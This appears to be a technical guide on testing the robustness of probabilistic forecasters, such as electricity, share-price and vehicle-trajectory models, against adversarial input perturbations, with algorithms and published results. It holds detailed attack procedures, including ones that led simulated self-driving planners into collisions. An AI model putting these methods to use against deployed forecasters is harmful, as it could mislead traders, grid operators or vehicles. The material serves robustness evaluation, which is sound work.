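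Sampling more futures doesn't remove other kinds of variation. Yoon and colleagues draw 100 futures per forecast and repeat each experiment ten times. For the last step of the exchange-rate forecasts, with an attack budget of 0.6, the attacked model's error averaged 16.4% of the true values, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points between runs. A single run of each model could easily have put a defended model and its undefended counterpart in the wrong order. Yoon and colleagues compare the two run by run, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which depends on the sign and rank of the differences.

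### Checks on the verdict

The tester should judge an attack on noise draws that the search hasn't used, because a search can exploit accidents in its own draws. Picking the best of several results makes the problem worse. Suppose the search yields nine perturbations, one for each value of the constant c, and none has any real effect. The tester estimates each one's effect on the return from a separate set of 50 sampled futures. With s = 0.25, each estimate has a standard error of 0.035, and the largest of the nine will be about 0.05 on average. That is more than the 0.03 by which Dang-Nhu and colleagues place their target beyond the threshold. Re-estimating the selected perturbation's effect on fresh draws removes this upward bias.

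The clean and attacked forecasts should share those fresh draws. If predicted consumption has a standard deviation of 0.3 kilowatts, estimating a shift in its mean to within a standard error of 0.01 takes 1,800 futures per forecast when the draws are independent. If sharing draws gives the two forecasts a correlation of 0.99, it takes only 18. Using the same random seed for both forecasts is usually enough to share draws, but some sampling routines, including common ones for count data, use a varying number of random numbers per draw, so the two runs stop using the same random numbers for corresponding draws. Windmann and colleagues similarly score clean and faulty inputs on the same test windows.

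Sorting both sets of futures and then averaging |y − y′| over the pairs gives W1. Averaging over pairs that share a draw, without sorting, gives only an upper estimate. For example, if an attack made the model use −η wherever it had used η, the distribution would still be N(0,1), so W1 would be 0, but the pairs would be 1.6 apart on average.

The attack should also be compared with random perturbations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends trying at least 10,000 random perturbations of the permitted size on each input and checking that they succeed less often than the white-box attack. For a forecaster that responds linearly to 168 readings, a typical random perturbation moves the expected statistic about 8% as far as the best perturbation of the same Euclidean norm, and the best of 10,000 random ones moves it about 30% as far. If a gradient attack barely beats the random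 perturbations, its gradient is probably faulty. Evaluating 10,000 perturbations with 10,000 futures each would take a lot of computation, so a tester can screen them with a few shared draws and re-evaluate only the best.

The same recommendations include measuring the success rate per input, counting an input as vulnerable if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If an attack with an upward target flips the decision on half of the inputs and an attack with a downward target flips it on the other half, every input is vulnerable, even though each attack succeeds on only 50%.

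A success rate at a single budget is not very informative, because the tester can usually find one budget at which the attack looks harmless and another at which it looks devastating. Plotting success against the budget avoids this problem. The plot should start at zero, where any flips come from sampling noise, and include a curve for random perturbations. The curve's shape still needs interpretation. When Yoon and colleagues attack the first hour of electricity forecasts, the error rises from 7% of the true values with no attack to 54% at a budget of 0.8, then stays at about 56% up to 1.4. This plateau may only mean that the attack had reached its preset targets.

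The report should also state how many futures the attacker draws at each step of the search. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) tested image classifiers with built-in noise against attacks that averaged 80 simulations per step, and acknowledged that much larger numbers would weaken its results. If success keeps rising as the attacker draws more futures, the test still understates how vulnerable the forecaster is.

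Some systems act on so few sampled futures that the same perturbed input can succeed in one run and fail in the next. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) argues that a randomised classifier has no fixed set of adversarial examples, so success has to be measured as a rate over the model's random draws. The attacker may also get more than one try. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) shows that an attacker who keeps querying a randomised defence can succeed more often than against a fixed version of it. If a perturbation has a 5% chance of flipping the decision in each independent run of the forecaster, the chance of at least one flip in 20 runs is 64%.

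## Running the attack on recurrent forecasters

An attack uses gradient descent to adjust the forecaster's input, rather than its weights as in training. The steps below use the reparameterization estimator, which treats each sampled future as a function of the input and the noise draws.

1. Choose the statistic χ, the target t and the limits on the perturbation, and set δ = 0.
2. Draw fresh noise for L futures. A 24-hour forecast with L = 50 needs 1,200 standard normal numbers.
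3. Feed x + δ through the network once, copy the resulting hidden state L times, and run the sampling loop from each copy with its own noise. Reading the history involves no randomness, so there is no need to repeat it for each future. With 168 hours of history this takes 168 + 50 × 24 = 1,368 network steps instead of 50 × 192 = 9,600.
4. Compute χ for each future, average the results, and compute the loss from the average and the target.
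5. Backpropagate the loss through the L futures and the shared history to get its gradient with respect to δ.
6. Move δ a short distance against the gradient.
7. Enforce the limits, for example by shrinking δ if it exceeds the budget.
8. Save δ and its norm, then return to step 2. Repeat about 1,000 times.
9. Re-estimate the effect of the most promising saved perturbations on new noise draws, pick the best one within the budget, and measure its effect on a further set of draws.

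The score-function estimator changes steps 3 and 5. The program samples the futures without tracking gradients, then differentiates

2(χ̄ − t) · (1/L) Σₗ (χₗ − β) log q(y⁽ˡ⁾ | x + δ)

while holding the average χ̄, the individual statistics χₗ, the baseline β and the sampled values constant. The value of this expression has no useful meaning, but its gradient is the score-function estimate for the squared distance.

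### Penalty or projection

Projected gradient descent enforces the budget directly in step 7. For the maximum norm, the program clips each δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε. For the Euclidean norm, it multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖ whenever ‖δ‖ exceeds ε. The relative norm reduces to the Euclidean case if the program searches over the relative changes uᵢ = δᵢ/xᵢ.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues instead minimise the penalised sum ‖δ‖ + c · φ for several values of c, because earlier work had repeatedly found the constrained problem very difficult. They use projection only to keep share prices positive. This can't affect a final result with ε below 1, because a perturbation that small can't lower any price by 100%. Liu and colleagues later used projection on a forecaster of the same general kind, so the constrained problem is workable.

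A simple model shows how the two methods differ. Suppose that the expected return has to rise by 0.03 to reach the target, and that each 0.01 of perturbation norm, used in the best direction, raises it by 0.005. With a squared distance, the penalised sum is then

‖δ‖ + c(0.03 − 0.5‖δ‖)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives a remaining distance of 1/c. If 1/c is more than 0.03, the minimum is instead at δ = 0.

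| c | Norm of the perturbation | Rise in expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.029 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.060 | 0.030 |

Of the nine values of c used for share prices, the four smallest produce no perturbation here. At a budget of 0.05, the best perturbation that fits comes from c = 100 and raises the return by 0.020, whereas projection would use the whole budget and raise it by 0.025. At a budget of 0.03, no value of c gives a nonzero perturbation that fits, while projection raises the return by 0.015. A tester who uses the penalty can recover most of this difference by shrinking the perturbation for a large c to the budget, or by keeping the smaller perturbations from earlier steps of the search.

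Yoon and colleagues penalise ‖δ‖² instead of ‖δ‖. This also helps, because the penalty's pull towards zero weakens as the perturbation shrinks, so even a small c gives a non-zero result. In the example, c = 1 gives a norm of 0.012 and c = 10 gives 0.043.

One practical advantage of the penalty is that a single sweep over c yields perturbations of many sizes, which a tester can reuse for every budget on a plot of success against ε. Projection needs a separate search for each budget.

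### Published settings and run times

The table gives the settings Dang-Nhu and colleagues used. Both networks are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a common type of recurrent network. RMSProp and Adam are versions of gradient descent that divide each entry's step by the recent size of its gradient.

| Setting | Share prices | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One layer, 25 hidden units | Three layers, 40 hidden units each |
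| Input and forecast | 241 days, then 10 | 168 hours, then 24 |
| Method of descent | RMSProp | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Iterations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Futures per gradient (L) | 50 | 50 |
| Values of c | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and so on up to 1,000,000 | 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 times each power of ten, from 0.1 up to 300 |
| Run time on one graphics card | About 24 hours per model and test year | About 3 hours per 256 inputs |

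The attack on each network used the same descent method as its training. A simple search set the learning rate and number of iterations, because repeated attacks take so much computation. A full sweep for one target samples 1,000 × 50 × 9 = 450,000 futures for one share and 900,000 for one electricity input.

Training a share-price model took less than an hour, but attacking it took 24 hours, so attacking all 32 models in the experiment takes about a month of computing. At three hours per batch, attacking the 2,590 electricity inputs takes about 30 hours. It isn't clear whether these times cover every value of c, so timing a small batch first would help anyone planning a test.

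On share prices, larger values of c brought the forecast closer to the target but needed larger perturbations, as the simple model predicts. L = 50 was a compromise based on runs with c fixed at 1,000. A small L allows more updates for the same computation, so the loss can fall sooner, but noisier gradients usually make the final loss higher. A forecaster with noisier gradients may need an L above 50.

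### Attacks on share-price forecasts

Dang-Nhu and colleagues divided the daily prices of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2000 into eight overlapping four-year periods. For each period, they trained four models on the first three years and tested them on the last, giving test years from 1993 to 2000. An earlier study had found these years exceptionally profitable for this sort of trading, so the gains at stake were larger than they would have been in later decades.

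The first experiment tested whether the attacks could change "buy", "sell" and "uncertain" labels. At ε = 0.1, which allows a change of 0.64% in every price, the reparameterization attack succeeded "in 16% more cases" than the score-function attack. This could mean 16 percentage points or 16% of the score-function attack's success rate. If the reparameterization attack succeeded about 80% of the time, as the results for conditional forecasts suggest, the score-function attack still changed most labels, about 64% on the first reading and 69% on the second.

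The gap probably reflects a real difference between the two estimators at L = 50, because the missing baseline matters little for share returns. Sampling more futures per step would improve the score-function estimator and narrow the gap.

In the conditional experiment, which fixed the day-ten price close to the last known one, about 80% of the attacks succeeded at ε = 0.1. The success rates were very similar to those without the condition. A condition that few futures satisfy would be harder for the attacker, but the experiment doesn't test one.

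The second experiment attacked a long-short portfolio with ten shares on each side and a horizon of ten days. Without an attack, the portfolio gained about 0.96% of the invested capital over that period, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. A perturbation of norm 0.016 on each input was enough to turn the gain into a loss. To cause a loss, the attack has to make the forecasts point the wrong way, because a trader using a randomly scrambled ranking would roughly break even before trading costs. The attack can do this reliably because its targets come from the true future returns.

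In both experiments, the first effects appeared at a norm of about 0.01, equivalent to changing one price by 1% or each of the 241 prices by 0.06%. Such small changes have an effect partly because the predicted returns differ little between shares, so a small shift is enough to move a share across the buy/sell threshold or to the other end of the ranking. The norm at which a label first flips therefore depends on how close the prediction was to the threshold as well as how sensitive the network is. Measuring how much the expected return shifts for each input would separate the two.

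### Attacks on electricity forecasts

In the electricity experiment, Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked a DeepAR implementation that other programmers had written and trained. The data are hourly readings from 370 customers. The training data ran to August 2014, and the attacked inputs came from September. The researchers aimed to raise or lower expected consumption at hour 18 by half.

At ε = 0.8, the median forecast fell by 20% under the downward attack and rose by about 15% under the upward one. At ε = 1.0, the downward attack lowered at least 70% of the forecasts by 20% or more. So a typical attack at these budgets covered less than half the distance to its target. The paper attributes the difference between the two directions to the dataset, because the share-price experiments showed no such difference.

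Input scaling can produce some of the shift even if the network has no weakness. The program divides each input by its average and multiplies the forecast by the same average. If it recomputes the average after the perturbation, lowering every reading by 6% lowers the whole forecast by 6%, whatever the network does. With a relative norm, a budget of 0.8 spread evenly over 168 readings allows a change of 6.2% in each. A median fall of 20% is about three times what this uniform change produces, so most of the damage comes from how the changes are arranged across the readings. A tester can run the uniform change for comparison with only one extra forecast.

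The reparameterization attack also lowered the electricity forecasts further than the score-function attack did. This comparison is less fair than the one for share prices, because the lack of a baseline adds far more noise to the score-function gradient estimates on electricity.

In the examples of the downward attack, the perturbed forecast follows the original closely for the first few hours and then falls well below it. The loss includes only hour 18, so the search does not directly target the early hours. An operator comparing the forecast with incoming consumption data would see good agreement at first and might therefore trust the later hours more.

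### A repeat of the attack on four datasets

Yoon and colleagues used the reparameterization estimator to run the same kind of attack on a different implementation of DeepAR, from the forecasting library GluonTS. The table shows the undefended model's average error over ten runs as a percentage of the recorded values, for attacks on the first and the last step of the forecast.

| Data | Step attacked | No attack | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.4 |
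|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | First hour | 7.1 | 16.5 | 47.2 | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| Electricity | Hour 24 | 9.3 | 13.7 | 25.9 | 40.3 | 53.8 |
| Road traffic | First hour | 14.6 | 22.0 | 46.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Road traffic | Hour 24 | 18.3 | 21.2 | 30.9 | 43.5 | 56.1 |
| Exchange rates | First day | 0.8 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 28.4 | 35.6 |
| Exchange rates | Day 30 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 16.4 | 21.0 | 24.3 |
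| M4-Daily | First day | 1.8 | 9.2 | 25.4 | 39.8 | 47.1 |
| M4-Daily | Day 14 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 24.7 | 37.6 | 44.2 |

The attack worked on all four datasets. For electricity and road traffic, the input covers 96 hours, so ε = 0.2 allows a change of about 2% in each reading. Changes of this size more than doubled the error for the first hour of the electricity forecast.

The first step was usually easier to disturb than the last. At ε = 0.6, the electricity error was 47% for the first hour and 26% for hour 24. One likely reason is that the network reads the last recorded value immediately before it predicts the first hour, and a relative norm of 0.6 lets the attacker change that value alone by as much as 60%. Any effect on hour 24 has to persist through 23 more steps of the loop. A test that covers only the first step may therefore overstate the risk to a user who cares about the end of the forecast.

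These results confirm that the basic attack works in another implementation and on other kinds of data. They don't include a repeat of the trading experiments or a comparison of the two estimators. Their figures also include the forecaster's ordinary error, so they can't be compared directly with the 15% and 20% shifts reported for hour 18.

The experiments were run from 2020 to 2022 on recurrent networks, which later designs have partly replaced. They are still the usual reference. *INTARG*, from April 2026, for example, cites the 2020 paper for attacks on probabilistic autoregressive forecasters. A tester with a newer model can reuse the method, but the onset and success rates may differ.

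### Misleading one forecast through other series

Some recurrent forecasters predict several related series together, such as the consumption of ten households. The forecast for household 1 then depends on the histories of the other nine, and an attacker who can't touch household 1's meter may still be able to change its forecast. Liu and colleagues call this a sparse indirect attack. It brings the expected statistic close to the target under three limits:

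- the history of the target series stays unchanged;
- at most κ of the other series change;
- no single value changes by more than ε.

The limit on the number of series makes the problem hard to solve exactly, because the attacker would have to compare every possible group. With κ = 5, nine candidates give 126 groups, which is manageable, but 369 candidates give more than 50 billion. The paper proposes two approximations.

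The deterministic version first runs projected gradient descent on all the series, without applying the limit on how many can be changed, and clips each change to the range from −ε to ε. It then adds up the absolute changes within each series, keeps the changes to the κ series with the largest totals, and sets the rest to zero.

This procedure has two weaknesses. First, the published algorithm resets the changes to the target series to zero only at the end, so the search may rely on changes that the final perturbation can't contain. This is easy to avoid by resetting them after every update. Second, if the target is out of reach and the search runs long enough, most values end up at the limit, so the totals for different series become nearly equal and are of little use for ranking the series. Running the search again on the chosen κ series alone remedies both weaknesses, since it lets the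 remaining changes make up for the deleted ones.

The other version chooses the series at random and learns the probabilities. It changes series i with probability

rᵢ = κ√γᵢ / √(d · Σⱼγⱼ)

where d is the number of series and the γᵢ are adjustable weights. If the program selects a series, it draws the changes from a normal distribution whose mean and spread are also adjustable. Otherwise the series stays as it was. Gradient descent then tunes the weights and the normal distributions to minimise the average loss. The paper calls this component a sparse layer.

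By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the probabilities from the formula add up to at most κ, so the attack changes at most κ series on average, though a single draw can change more. With ten series, κ = 3 and equal weights, each series has a probability of 0.3. If one series is the target and stays fixed, the attack changes 2.7 series on average but more than three in 27% of draws. A tester can enforce a firm limit by discarding those draws.

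The formula also prevents the attack from concentrating on one series. The attack selects each series with probability at most κ/√d, which is about 32% when κ = 1 and there are ten series.

For each series i, the program draws a standard normal number uᵢ and selects the series if uᵢ ≤ Φ⁻¹(rᵢ). This rule is a threshold, although the paper describes the layer as fully differentiable. A small change in a weight almost never changes the selection, so the plain reparameterization estimator gives the weights a gradient of zero, as it does for threshold statistics. To learn which series to attack, an implementation needs either a smooth version of the selection or the score-function estimator for this part.

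The published algorithm for the random version also does not clip the changes, although it lists the limit ε as a property of the result. Changes drawn from a normal distribution can exceed ε, so a tester should add clipping before comparing the two versions.

### Results of the sparse indirect attack

Liu and colleagues attacked DeepVAR, a relative of DeepAR that predicts many series jointly, on ten series at a time. The data were hourly electricity readings, hourly occupancy of car lanes in San Francisco, half-hourly taxi rides in New York and daily Wikipedia page views. They targeted the last step of one series, except in the lane data, where they targeted the last two hours of two series.

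The weighted quantile loss measures the damage by comparing nine predicted quantiles (10%, 20%, ..., 90%) with the recorded value and dividing by the size of the recorded values. It approximates the CRPS as a fraction of the recorded values. The table shows how much each attack raised this loss on an undefended model.

| Data | κ = 1, deterministic | κ = 1, random | κ = 5, deterministic | κ = 5, random | κ = 9, deterministic | κ = 9, random |
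|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | +20% | +50% | +102% | +214% | +190% | +255% |
| Road traffic | −4% | +6% | +21% | +19% | +103% | +78% |
| Taxi rides | +8% | +20% | +67% | +58% | +111% | +105% |
| Wikipedia views | +48% | +86% | +159% | +205% | +282% | +384% |

An indirect attack is possible. When the attacker controlled five of the nine other electricity series, the loss at least doubled, even though the target series' own history was unaltered. A defence that validates only the readings of the series being forecast would miss such an attack.

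But the changes were large. The limit ε was half of the largest value in the recorded history, so for a group of households with a peak of 10 kilowatts, the attacker could add 5 kilowatts to any reading. Someone looking at one of the altered series would probably notice, although the paper describes the attack as hard to perceive because it alters few series.

The attacks were much weaker on some data when they could change only a few series. On road traffic, changing one or three series with the deterministic attack slightly lowered the loss, even though each experiment reported the larger error from two targets. These attacks failed, since leaving the input unchanged (δ = 0) would have done more harm. The lanes may have little influence on one another, or deleting the other series may have removed the changes that mattered. Repeating the search on the chosen series would help to tell these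 explanations apart. The choice of target also matters. When the target was the first hour of a single lane, changing one series raised the loss by 6% and changing five raised it by 61%.

The random version was stronger on electricity and Wikipedia views at every κ shown, but on road traffic and taxi rides it was stronger only at κ = 1. The comparison at κ = 1 is not quite fair because the random version can change several series in one draw. Its effect also varied more. On electricity at κ = 1, the average relative error was 0.62 under the random version, with a reported spread of 0.63, and 0.49 under the deterministic version, with a spread of 0.25. An attack that usually does little harm and occasionally does a lot can have a high average without being useful to someone who gets only one attempt.

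Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attack on a single-series forecaster would transfer. They used DeepAR to find a perturbation of electricity series 5, then gave the altered series to DeepVAR, whose loss on series 1 rose from 0.288 to 0.322. A perturbation of the same series computed on DeepVAR itself raised the loss to 0.390, three times the increase. The gap is unsurprising, since the DeepAR attack was designed to change the forecast for series 5 and used no information about series 1.

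Forecasters that don't sample can have the same weakness. On road traffic data, the deterministic attack raised the squared error of Informer, a point forecaster, from 0.055 to 1.31 at κ = 9. Changing a single series had almost no effect in this test either.

### Signs that an attack has failed

A weak result can mean that the forecaster is robust or that the search went wrong. The following signs point to the search.

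| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The loss falls during the search, but the effect disappears on new noise draws | The search reused the same draws and adapted to them | Draw fresh noise at every step, or fix a much larger set |
| The loss levels off and keeps fluctuating | The gradient is mostly noise, or the steps are too long | Raise L, then shorten the steps |
| The loss levels off above zero with a steady average near the target | The printed loss includes the variance of the estimate | Recompute the loss with many more futures |
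| A larger budget gives no more damage | The attack has reached its target, or the search stops before it uses the budget | Compare the average with t and ‖δ‖ with ε |
| δ stays at or near zero | c is too small, or the statistic has a slope of zero | Raise c, then check the gradient with shared noise draws |
| The error under attack is lower than the clean error | A later step removed the useful changes, or the target lies closer to the truth | Add δ = 0 to the candidates and try a target on the other side |

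The search can adapt to the noise more than one might expect, because a long input gives it many values to adjust. Suppose that no perturbation changes expected consumption, but that each sampled future responds to each of 168 readings with a random slope of standard deviation 0.1. Over a fixed set of 50 futures, the slopes don't average to exactly zero, so a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 1 kilowatt can shift the average of those futures by about 0.18 kilowatts, even though its average effect on new draws is zero. With a fixed set of 10,000 futures, the false shift would be about 0.013 kilowatts.

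The tester can check whether a plateau comes from noisy gradients by computing the gradient twice at the same δ with independent noise and measuring the cosine similarity of the two results. A cosine near 1 means the noise is negligible, and one near 0 means the steps are almost random. If the cosine is 0.1 at L = 50, the noise contributes nine times as much as the signal to the gradient's squared length, and raising L to 450 would make the two equal. The tester can also shorten the steps, because a search with noisy gradients never settles. If each of 168 values keeps fluctuating by 0.01, the fluctuations alone have a norm of 0.13, which wastes part of a small budget.

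A plateau in the printed loss can be harmless, because sampling noise keeps the penalty term above zero even when the attack succeeds perfectly. For the share returns used by Dang-Nhu and colleagues, the variance of an average over 50 futures adds about 0.00125 to the squared distance. At c = 1,000, the penalty term would therefore level off at about 1.25. Recomputing the term with 10,000 futures would lower it to about 0.006.

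The plateau that Yoon and colleagues found for the first hour of electricity forecasts also appears on road traffic, at a similar level of about 56%. If their targets were half and twice the prediction, as Liu and colleagues' were, reaching the lower target would cause an error of about 50%. A larger budget could then add little unless it also let the attack reach the upper target. A tester who sees this plateau should rerun the attack with a more distant target before concluding that the error can't go higher.

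## Testing models with latent codes or discrete outputs

Many models that predict the paths of road users, including AgentFormer, are conditional variational autoencoders. They draw a latent code z from a normal distribution that depends on the observed path x, and a decoder g then turns the code into a future path:

z = μ(x) + σ(x)η

y = g(x, z)

The observed path enters both lines, so a perturbation has two routes to the forecast. For a single input value and a one-number code, the reparameterization gradient is

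∇y = ∂g/∂x + (∂g/∂z)(∇μ + η∇σ)

The first term is the decoder's direct response, and the second is the effect of the shifted code. Suppose a car's predicted sideways position is y = 3v + 2z, where v is its observed sideways speed and z has mean 4v and standard deviation 1. Raising v by 0.1 metres per second moves the predicted position by 0.3 metres through the decoder and another 0.8 metres through the code. A program that blocks gradients at the sampling step would count only the 0.3 metres. This bug is hard to spot because the gradient isn't zero and the attack still makes some progress.

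In some models, a perturbation can't change the distribution of latent codes. Social-GAN, an older predictor, draws its codes from a standard normal distribution whatever the input, so a perturbation can make one intention more likely than another only by changing how the decoder uses the code.

### The Deterministic Attack

The obvious attack draws K codes, decodes each one and pushes the paths away from the recorded future. Cao and colleagues write it as

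maximise minₖ ‖g(x + δ, zₖ) − y‖²

where y is now the recorded path. The minimum is there because the field usually scores a predictor by the closest of its K paths. They argue that the random codes obscure the gradient. For a normal code, though, the reparameterization estimator does give a valid gradient, and the randomness only makes it noisy. The minimum adds to the noise because only the closest path contributes at each step, and which path is closest changes from draw to draw.

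Their Deterministic Attack removes the randomness while searching for the perturbation:

1. Compute the mean code at the perturbed input, μ(x + δ).
2. Decode it into a single path, g(x + δ, μ(x + δ)).
3. Differentiate the squared distance between this path and the recorded one, through both the decoder and the mean code.
4. Update δ by projected gradient descent, and repeat 20 times.
5. Run the ordinary sampled model on the perturbed input and score the closest of five paths.

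The code stays at its mean, but the mean changes with δ, so δ can still affect the forecast by both routes. On nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving, the attack could move each observed position by up to 0.5 or 1 metre. AgentFormer's average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and recorded positions, rose from 1.86 metres to 5.09 metres under the 0.5-metre limit and 8.57 metres under the 1-metre limit.

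Cao and colleagues compared the Deterministic Attack with two others that also avoid sampling. One maximises the change in the distribution of codes, and the other the change in the network's internal summary of the observed path. Both did less damage than the Deterministic Attack, which is unsurprising because neither directly targets the forecast.

The evidence against sampling is indirect, because it comes from training a small version of AgentFormer on attacked inputs, where a stronger attack should make the model more robust. At a budget of 1 metre, the model's error under attack was 11.53 metres without such training, 9.20 after training with the attack through sampling and 4.35 after training with the Deterministic Attack. But the sampling version also maximised a different loss, the model's whole training loss. The training procedure also took only two gradient steps per example,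 which leaves noise little chance to average out. Sampling may work much better than it did here for a tester who can run 1,000 steps with 50 futures each.

### When the mean code misleads

The shortcut works best when the decoded path changes smoothly with the code and the mean code gives a typical path. Both conditions may fail at a junction. For example, a decoder might place a car y = 4 tanh(5z) metres to the right, where the code z has mean m and standard deviation 1. Most positive codes then give a right turn and most negative codes a left turn.

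If a perturbation moves the mean latent code m from 0.2 to −0.2, the path decoded from it moves from 3 metres right to 3 metres left. The share of sampled paths that go right falls only from 58% to 42%, so an attack that looks completely successful when only the mean code is decoded has little effect on the sampled forecast.

The opposite error occurs at m = 1, where 84% of the sampled paths turn right. The decoder is almost flat at the mean code, so the deterministic gradient with respect to m is only 0.004. The true gradient of the expected position is 1.94, because the perturbation could still change which way the path turns for many codes near zero. A search that uses the size of the gradient would stall here, but one that uses only its sign would keep moving in the correct direction, at least in this example.

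Fixing the code at its mean also removes σ from the model, so the attacker can't target a statistic that depends on spread, such as the chance that a car enters the next lane.

In both situations, the tester can use the Deterministic Attack to find a starting point, then continue with sampled codes and the statistic that matters. The final evaluation should use the same sampler the user runs, which for AgentFormer is the learned one.

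### Paths that a car could drive

An attacker who can move each position by a metre can greatly change a car's apparent motion. nuScenes records two positions per second, so moving the last position forward by 1 metre and the one before it back by 1 metre raises the car's apparent speed by 4 metres per second. A formula that extends the last observed motion for six seconds would then be wrong by about 14 metres on average, more than AgentFormer's error under attack. A large error at this budget may therefore mean only that the predictor relied on an impossible history.

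*AdvDO* prevents this by searching over the car's controls instead of its positions. It uses a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel:

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜΔt

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜκₜΔt

where v is speed, θ is heading, a is acceleration and κ is the curvature of the path. The position then follows from speed and heading. Every step is differentiable, so the attacker can pass the gradient of the prediction error back to a and κ and keep both within a real car's limits.

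The attacker first needs the original controls, but positions recorded half a second apart give poor estimates of them. The maximum acceleration computed directly from nuScenes is over 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage. *AdvDO* therefore fits a finer path through the recorded positions before searching for the attack. Its loss also penalises coming too close to other vehicles and straying more than about a metre from the original path.

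The paper tested AgentFormer and Trajectron++, another predictor with latent codes, each with and without a street map. The table gives the average displacement error in metres. The planning-aware version of this metric weights each error by how much the self-driving car's plan depends on that prediction.

| Model | Clean error | Attack with the current state fixed | Full attack | Planning-aware, clean | Planning-aware, full attack |
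|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, map | 1.83 | 2.23 | 3.39 | 1.38 | 2.05 |
| AgentFormer, no map | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 | 1.46 | 2.24 |
| Trajectron++, map | 1.88 | 2.48 | 3.20 | 1.42 | 2.11 |
| Trajectron++, no map | 2.10 | 2.49 | 3.58 | 1.76 | 2.46 |

The full attack raised the ordinary error by 70% to 85% and the planning-aware error by 40% to 53%. When the attacker could not change the car's position or motion at the moment of prediction, the ordinary error rose by only 15% to 32%. So most of the damage depends on changing where the car is or how it is moving at that moment. The test still compares the forecast with the original recorded future, even though a car that is really going faster will end up somewhere else, so some of the added error isn't a fault in the predictor.

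About 10% of the paths from an earlier search-based attack broke the curvature limit. After *AdvDO* corrected the attack's limits, the attack raised the error by no more than about 3%. A tester who had run only that attack would have wrongly called all four models robust.

*AdvDO* also connected the predictor to two planners in 150 scenes. When the self-driving car had to follow a six-second plan without revising it, the attack caused 26 collisions with a rule-based planner. With a more flexible planner, the car collided 10 times and left the road 43 times. Replanning every half second reduced collisions to 12 with the rule-based planner and 7 with the flexible one, which now left the road 23 times, even though the attack then targeted six predictions in a row. The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and couldn't brake or swerve, so real traffic might have avoided some of the collisions.

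*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) addresses the mismatch between the altered past and the recorded future. Its example is a driver who wants to turn left while appearing not to. An attack that changes only the observed path may bring the car to a point where it can no longer turn left, which makes the "wrong" forecast correct. The proposed method perturbs the controls for both the past and the future, and keeps the whole path close to the original manoeuvre. It can also search for a path that ends in a collision the predictor does not predict.

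Their loss averages the error over K sampled paths, which is appropriate for an attack on an expected statistic. This average can be much larger than the best-of-K error. If four paths are wrong by 10 metres and one by 1 metre, the average error is 8.2 metres and the best-of-five error is 1 metre.

All of these attacks need the model's gradients, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls for more black-box tests because most driving systems don't expose their models. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses only a yes-or-no check of whether the forecast has moved past a chosen threshold. The search starts from a random altered path that passes the check. It then alternates between steps that keep the path about the same distance from the original and steps that bring it closer, rejecting any step that fails the check. On Trajectron++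 and Grip++, the attack made a car appear to be starting a different manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of cases with perturbations below 0.45 metres. A version designed to reduce accuracy multiplied the prediction error by 1.9 to 4.2.

Li and colleagues impose no vehicle model and rely on closeness to the original path to keep the result realistic, but closeness doesn't guarantee realism. At two positions per second, moving three successive positions by 0.45 metres in alternating directions changes the implied acceleration by 7.2 metres per second squared, as much as hard braking. The yes-or-no test also becomes unreliable when the forecast is random, because a step can pass by chance. Basing the test on the average of many sampled paths, with the same latent codes before and after each step, makes this less likely.

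### Mixtures and implicit reparameterization

A mixture forecast also combines distinct outcomes, but for each sample it explicitly picks one component at random and then draws a value from it. Suppose a household uses about 3 kilowatts when its heater is on and 1 when it is off, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the forecaster gives "on" a probability of w = 0.5. The expected value is 1 + 2w, so its gradient with respect to w is 2. But ordinary reparameterization gives a gradient of 0, because a small change in w almost never changes which component the forecaster picks.

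Implicit reparameterization avoids the discrete choice by working with the cumulative distribution function of the whole mixture, F. Any sampled value y corresponds to a uniform random number u = F(y). Holding u fixed while the perturbation changes both F and y gives

0 = ∇F(y) + f(y)∇y

and therefore

∇y = −∇F(y)/f(y)

where f is the density, and ∇F(y) is the change in F with y held fixed. The program never has to invert F. For a single normal distribution the formula reduces to ∇μ + η∇σ, the usual result, and it also covers continuous distributions such as the gamma and Student's t, which have no convenient formula for turning noise into samples.

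The estimator is unbiased, but it can be very noisy when the components are far apart. To change smoothly into an "on" value, an "off" value has to cross the gap between 1 and 3 kilowatts, where the density is tiny and so the gradient is huge. In the example, 40% of the average gradient comes from values between 1.6 and 2.4 kilowatts, but only about one draw in 740 falls in that range. With 50 futures, the standard error is about 19, compared with a gradient of 2.

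A hybrid does much better here. It uses the score function for the choice of component and reparameterization within the component. The part for w is

(y − β) · ∇log wₖ

where wₖ is the probability of the component chosen and β is a baseline. With β = 2, this averages 2 with a standard error of 0.06. When the components overlap heavily, implicit reparameterization no longer has a gap to cross and is a reasonable choice. A tester can also sum over the components exactly at a single step, but with two components and 24 steps there are almost 17 million combinations.

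### Forecasters that sample tokens

Chronos, Amazon's pretrained forecaster, divides the input series by its mean absolute value s, then rounds each scaled value to one of B bins (*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, 2025). By default, the bins cover original values from about −15s to 15s. A language-model network reads the bin numbers as tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Chronos samples one, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

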